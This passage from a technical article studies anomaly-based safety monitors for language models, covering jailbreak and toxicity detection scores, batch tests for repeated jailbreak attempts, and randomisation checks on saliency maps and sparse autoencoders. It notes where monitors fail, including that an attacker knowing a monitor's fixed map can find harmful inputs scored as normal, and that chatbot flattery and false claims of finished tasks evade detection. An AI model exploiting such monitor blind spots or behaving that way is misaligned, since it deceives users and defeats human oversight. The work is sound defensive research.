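| Jailbreaks | 75.9 | 38.9 | 68.4 |
| Toxic chat messages | 65.1 | 46.7 | 65.9 |
| Spam | 68.0 | 44.2 | 93.9 |
| Hate speech | 56.7 | 58.5 | 53.0 |

Layer 0 appeared to succeed on the first three tasks, but this success disappeared once the lengths matched. The useful signal appeared only after the trained layers had processed the text. An untrained network lacks even the learned token vectors of layer 0, so it would probably do no better than the results in the middle column. This inference rests on one small model and one scoring rule. However, random layers could respond to repeated symbols or odd word order, which an average of token vectors does not capture.

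Length is sometimes a valid cue. If the jailbreaks an operator faces are longer than other prompts, a monitor that responds to length will catch many of them. But a token count would do the same with almost no computation, and both would flag a harmless user who pastes in a long document. The count is therefore a useful baseline for any monitor. Before concluding that an untrained network detects unsafe text, an operator should check that it beats the count on texts of equal length.

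### Toxic messages that score as normal

Saghir also computed nine features that describe how activations change from layer to layer, and scored them by their Mahalanobis distance from normal text. When text lengths were matched, the AUROC was 85.0% for jailbreaks and 84.8% for spam. The first version of the paper also reported 58.0% for toxic chat messages and 60.5% for hate speech. The revised version, *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, always counts a larger distance as more unusual, so it reports 42.0% and 39.5% instead. Under that rule, toxic messages tended to score as less unusual than ordinary messages.

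The explanation lies in how the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a group of texts splits into two parts. If the group has mean μ_A and covariance Σ_A, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=(\mu_A-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_A)$$

The first part of the average squared distance measures how far the centre of the group has moved, and the second measures how widely the group spreads. For normal text with nine features, the first part is about 0 and the second about 9. The centre of the toxic messages moved slightly, which added 0.52. But toxic messages were more alike than normal ones, which removed 2.09, so their average squared distance was 1.57 lower than that of normal messages. For jailbreaks, the centre moved much further, which added 7.35, and the spread hardly changed.

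The reversal occurs in several models. On five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, the AUROC for hate speech was always below 50%. For toxic chat messages, it was below 50% on four models and 50.0% on the fifth. Saghir also tested the original model on a separate collection of online comments and got an AUROC of 46.7% on a final test of 1,000 normal and 1,000 toxic comments.

A random projection doesn't correct this problem. Suppose a group has the same pattern of spread as normal text but only 80% of the variance, so that Σ_A = 0.8Σ. After any linear projection, the group's covariance is still 0.8 times that of normal text, so the group still looks too normal unless its centre is far enough from that of normal text to compensate.

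Reversing the score would catch more toxic messages but miss more jailbreaks. Saghir used some labelled examples to choose the direction separately for each task. On new data, this raised the average AUROC over the four tasks from 57.5% to 62.5%. The method needs labelled examples of the kinds of text the detector is supposed to find, so an operator couldn't use it for a failure that nobody has seen.

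### Single jailbreaks and batches of them

Jailbreaks are the most favourable case for anomaly detection, because they often have an unusual form as well as a harmful purpose. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports an F1 score of 96.1% for a Mahalanobis detector on 1,050 unfamiliar prompts and 954 familiar ones. More than half of the test prompts were unfamiliar, but real attacks are usually rare, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in practice.

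However, jailbreaks don't all look unusual in the same way. In plots of LLaMA-3.1-8B activations in *TERM* (2026), different families of jailbreaks appear in several regions, which overlap with harmless inputs. The plots cover only the first three principal components, so activations that overlap there may still be separate in a direction with less variance. The Mahalanobis distance can use such directions. A random projection to a few dimensions is less suitable because it reduces the distance most in those directions.

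Some attackers send many slightly different prompts until one works, and each prompt may look harmless on its own. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* therefore proposes comparing the activations of a batch of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference set. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features that differ, which helps an operator look for the cause. Here, those features revealed two groups of jailbreaks in nearly perpendicular directions, one of prompts that wrap a request in an elaborate frame and one of prompts that ask directly.

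Harmless traffic dilutes the signal in a batch. If attacks shift one feature by three standard deviations but make up only 1% of the prompts, the batch average moves by 0.03 standard deviations. The batch needs about 10,000 prompts for this shift to be three times the standard error of the average. If attacks make up 10%, about 100 prompts are enough.

A random projection increases the number of prompts needed in each batch. By the earlier calculation for isotropic noise, reducing 4,096 values to 128 multiplies that number by about 5.7, though the factor for real activations could be higher or lower. A service with heavy traffic could use larger batches, but the attack would have more time to succeed before the alarm.

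### Unusual and unsafe

A monitor of this kind follows the rule in the title of *Trust The Typical* (2026). The best argument for the rule is that trained safety classifiers are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Plots in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) show that the activations of better and worse answers from Llama 3.1-8B are harder to separate when the questions are less like the training data, so a classifier that relies on this separation may miss a bad answer. An anomaly detector can flag inputs unlike the classifier's training data for review by a person or a stronger model, without identifying what is wrong with the answer. On MOOD, the guard model and the anomaly score together caught more failures than the guard model alone, which supports this use.

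The argument can hold even if some alarms are false. Unusual conversations may be few enough to review, and reviewers can add each harmless kind they identify to the reference set. An operator might accept many false alarms to catch rare failures with severe consequences.

The argument against blocking every flagged conversation is that distance from normal data has no fixed relation to harm. Swahili text, for example, is far from an English reference set but harmless. Even when an alarm correctly identifies an attack, the attack may have failed. In Guo and colleagues' tests, between 18% and 49% of valid attack attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Their monitor is designed to detect exposure to an attack whether or not the attack succeeds, so blocking every conversation it flags would also block many that the model had handled well.

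Missed failures are the more serious objection, because reviewers only see conversations that set off an alarm. Flattery and false claims that a task is finished both use ordinary words. A harmful habit may also be part of normal behaviour. If a chatbot flatters its users in a third of the reference conversations, flattery will score as typical, and a careful correction might score as more unusual. Features that distinguish flattery from honest praise can help, but scoring still requires information about which of the two is acceptable.

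These objections also apply to anomaly detection with trained features. Random weights make the problem harder in the second design, because an untrained network that takes text as input can distinguish a change of subject from a change of purpose only by the words and their arrangement. In the first design, any ability to separate safe from unsafe behaviour comes from the trained model's activations, and from labels if the detector uses them.

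A monitor built on the first design could still be useful alongside a guard model if the operator separately measures how many unsafe conversations the random features catch that the guard model misses, and how many harmless but unfamiliar conversations they flag, such as those in another language or on a new subject, each as a share of conversations of that type. An AUROC for distinguishing unusual from usual text doesn't measure either rate. The measured rates may not hold if someone tries to evade the monitor, because a person who knows its fixed map can search for harmful inputs that it scores as normal.

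## Explanations and the untrained network as a control

An operator could monitor explanations of a model's behaviour and flag unusual ones, rather than monitoring its activations directly. One common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output and can be shown as a heat map over a photograph. Another comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's activations down into features that each ideally correspond to one concept.

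An explanation can reveal unusual behaviour only if it depends on what the model has learned. If a method gives much the same explanations for a trained model and for a copy with random weights, the explanations probably don't describe anything the model learned. In this test, the random network is a control for the explanation method and doesn't detect anything itself.

### Randomising the weights

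*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

The team replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, changed a lot. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. In a second test, the team trained classifiers to memorise shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten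 digit.

Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. This can happen in a network with one random convolutional layer because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is uniform across plain metal and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the weights are. A crack could therefore stand out in such a map even if the classifier did not use cracks to make its prediction.

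Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The black background of a digit has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit's outline stays visible. Random weights scrambled the signs of these maps, so Adebayo and colleagues found high similarity between the maps from trained and randomized networks when they compared absolute values, and almost none when they kept the signs.

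### The dispute over the test

Later critics accepted the principle but questioned its results for particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains no other object, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. They placed two ImageNet photographs side by side and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

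Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise makes the test too easy to pass. A common similarity measure depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average for independent random noise. A method that generated its maps at random would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the plain background of a photograph, no weights above them can make the background affect the output. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients in tests that blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the classifier. The randomisation test had ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

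Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them. Gradient-based methods scored worse under this version, which suggests that noise had improved their earlier scores. The second randomises all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex. No saliency method was consistently best across the datasets and networks they tried.

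The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. To see how both can be true, suppose two maps of 100 patches each have the value 2 in ten patches and 1 in the other 90, with a different ten in each map. Their cosine similarity is 120/130, or 0.92, although the highlighted patches don't overlap. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomisation of the last three layers, but a structural similarity of only about 0.5.

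Passing the test doesn't make an explanation useful for monitoring either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a linear model's gradient passes because it changes completely with the weights, but it is the same for every input. A detector that scored these gradients would give a cracked nut and a good one the same score.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

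An SAE approximates a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x\approx\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,d_j$$

The encoder computes the feature values z_j from x, and the decoder holds the directions d_j. There are many more features than activations, but only a few are active for any one token. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. An automatic interpretability score then measures how well a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

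Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, applied the randomisation test to this score. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
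- a similar copy that kept the trained token vectors
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no word looked the same twice

Only the last version scored near chance. The three versions with random weights scored much closer to the trained model, and for the largest Pythia model, their results overlapped with its results. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for the smallest models.

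The features themselves differed, however, in a way the average score does not show. Those from random models tended to respond to one token or a handful. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The activations of such features are easy to predict once the description names the token. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still matched their descriptions well.

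A random layer can keep words apart because a linear map doesn't destroy sparse structure. If x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are active, and only the directions they multiply have changed. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random nonlinear layers can make data look sparser than they were, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

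Heap and colleagues also discuss evidence in the other direction. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained models than with random ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a rare word often has a distinct meaning by itself. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand and needn't be rare. Deception is probably more like the fork, since whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model has done or knows.

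### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and put the randomness in the SAE. Their main tests used a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 activations and an SAE with 73,728 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions d_j are random and fixed, and the encoder learns.
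- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation threshold and the decoder are learned.

The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. Guessing would score 0.5 on either test. On causal editing, which tests whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

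The best restricted SAE varied by measure, so no single one matched the trained SAE on all of them. The table gives averages over three seeds for one common SAE design.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
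| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are less random than the name suggests because training can still change them. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a feature's alignment with a concept from about 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction is extremely unlikely to be able to match a given concept exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still allows a perpendicular component of 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

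The frozen encoder is closest to an untrained detector because its features respond to random combinations of activations. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Across several layers, models and SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining cases is weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

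### Weak metrics or useful random directions

Both teams favour the interpretation that the metrics are too weak to show whether an SAE has found the features a model uses. Neither concludes that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues support this interpretation with artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones.

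Probing also gives large SAEs an advantage, because it uses labels to pick the best of 73,728 features. Among that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept's direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the typical value. Some features will therefore look meaningful by luck.

On the other reading, random directions keep much of the information in the activations, and the scores correctly reflect this. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so some useful information probably survives. In the table, the SAE with a frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the one-feature probing test. However, its encoder is trained, and its random decoder directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations.

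The two readings are compatible, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A random feature with a good description could mislead a researcher who wants to know what concepts a model uses. An anomaly detector only needs the features to preserve the relevant information. But a detector for unforeseen failures has no labels for picking out the features that happen to be useful, so it must score all of them together. The probing results therefore probably overstate how well it could perform.

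The two studies also apply to different monitors. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, which left mostly information about individual words. This is a reason not to monitor text with an untrained network. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model's activations, and their results are more encouraging for a monitor that adds a random layer to them.

### Detecting shift through explanations

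Some researchers already compare explanations to detect distribution shift. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns of a table. For a linear model with independent columns, the Shapley value of column i is

$$S_i=a_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where a_i is the column's weight in the model and μ_i its average. They compute these values for familiar and new records and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If its AUROC is about 50%, they conclude that the model is using the new data in the same way as before.

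A trained model's explanations can indicate which changes in the data affect its predictions, which can prevent some alarms about harmless changes. Suppose a model predicts a nut's strength from its width and thread depth and gives its paint colour a weight of zero. A new paint changes the data, but the Shapley value for colour stays at zero. An untrained model with random weights would almost certainly give colour some weight, so its explanations would change with the paint even though the trained model's predictions would not.

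In one demonstration, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two columns, then raised the correlation between the columns from 0 to 0.2 without changing either column's distribution. With 50,000 records in each batch, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the columns detected no shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values around 10⁻¹⁵⁰. But a test on the sum of the two columns could also have detected this shift, and a random layer computes such sums, so the example doesn't show that explanations are necessary. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) extends the approach to LIME, another method for explaining single predictions.

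SAE features offer a similar approach for neural networks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them to look for new classes and changed inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that minor shifts in prompts, which SAEs can detect, can lower a language model's performance.

Harmless changes can affect the features too. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) studied 27 SAEs on eight language models and found that the same request activated different features when its context or format changed. New contexts and wrappers had stronger recurring effects than small edits to the text. A monitor could therefore raise false alarms whenever users adopt a new template. But ignoring all such features would be risky, because those that changed most consistently also contributed to the outputs of two safety classifiers.

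### Flagging unusual explanations with an untrained encoder

There seems to be no published test of using an untrained encoder to flag unusual explanations, so these related results are the only guide to its likely performance. An explanation may add little to the input. In a linear model, for example, multiplying each input value by its weight gives an explanation that is just a rescaled copy of the input. If no weight is zero, this rescaling leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, apart from the effect of λ, so a model with random weights would give the same scores. An alarm would therefore indicate that the input is unusual, but reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

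Explanations of nonlinear models can contain more than this, and a random layer would probably preserve much of it. The meaning of an alarm still depends on the explanation method. With guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, the detector could end up scoring edges. If a conversation activates an SAE feature that was never active in the reference set, an operator who looks at the features directly can read its description. After a random projection compresses the features to 128 numbers, the distance may still be large, but the operator can no longer tell from the alarm which feature was new. Counting new features is a simple alternative that avoids this loss.

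An operator can use a copy of the model with random weights to check where a detector's alarms come from. The operator would run the same detector, with the same false alarm limit, on the trained model's explanations, the random copy's explanations, and the raw inputs. If it catches the same anomalies in all three, the alarms probably come from the inputs. They may still be useful, but they aren't evidence of unusual reasoning by the trained model.

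Yona and Greenfeld's results suggest choosing test cases in which the correct explanations differ, most clearly by changing the model and keeping the inputs fixed. For example, engineers could train one classifier to recognise cracks in nuts and another on photographs in which every cracked nut has a red tag, so that it learns to rely on the tag. Both would then classify the same new photographs, some with tags and some without. A detector that uses only the photographs would give them the same scores whichever classifier was used. If a detector built from the first classifier's explanations flags the second's more often, it has detected a difference in how the two classifiers work. Repeating the comparison with and without the random encoder would show how much of the detector's ability to find this difference the encoder preserves.
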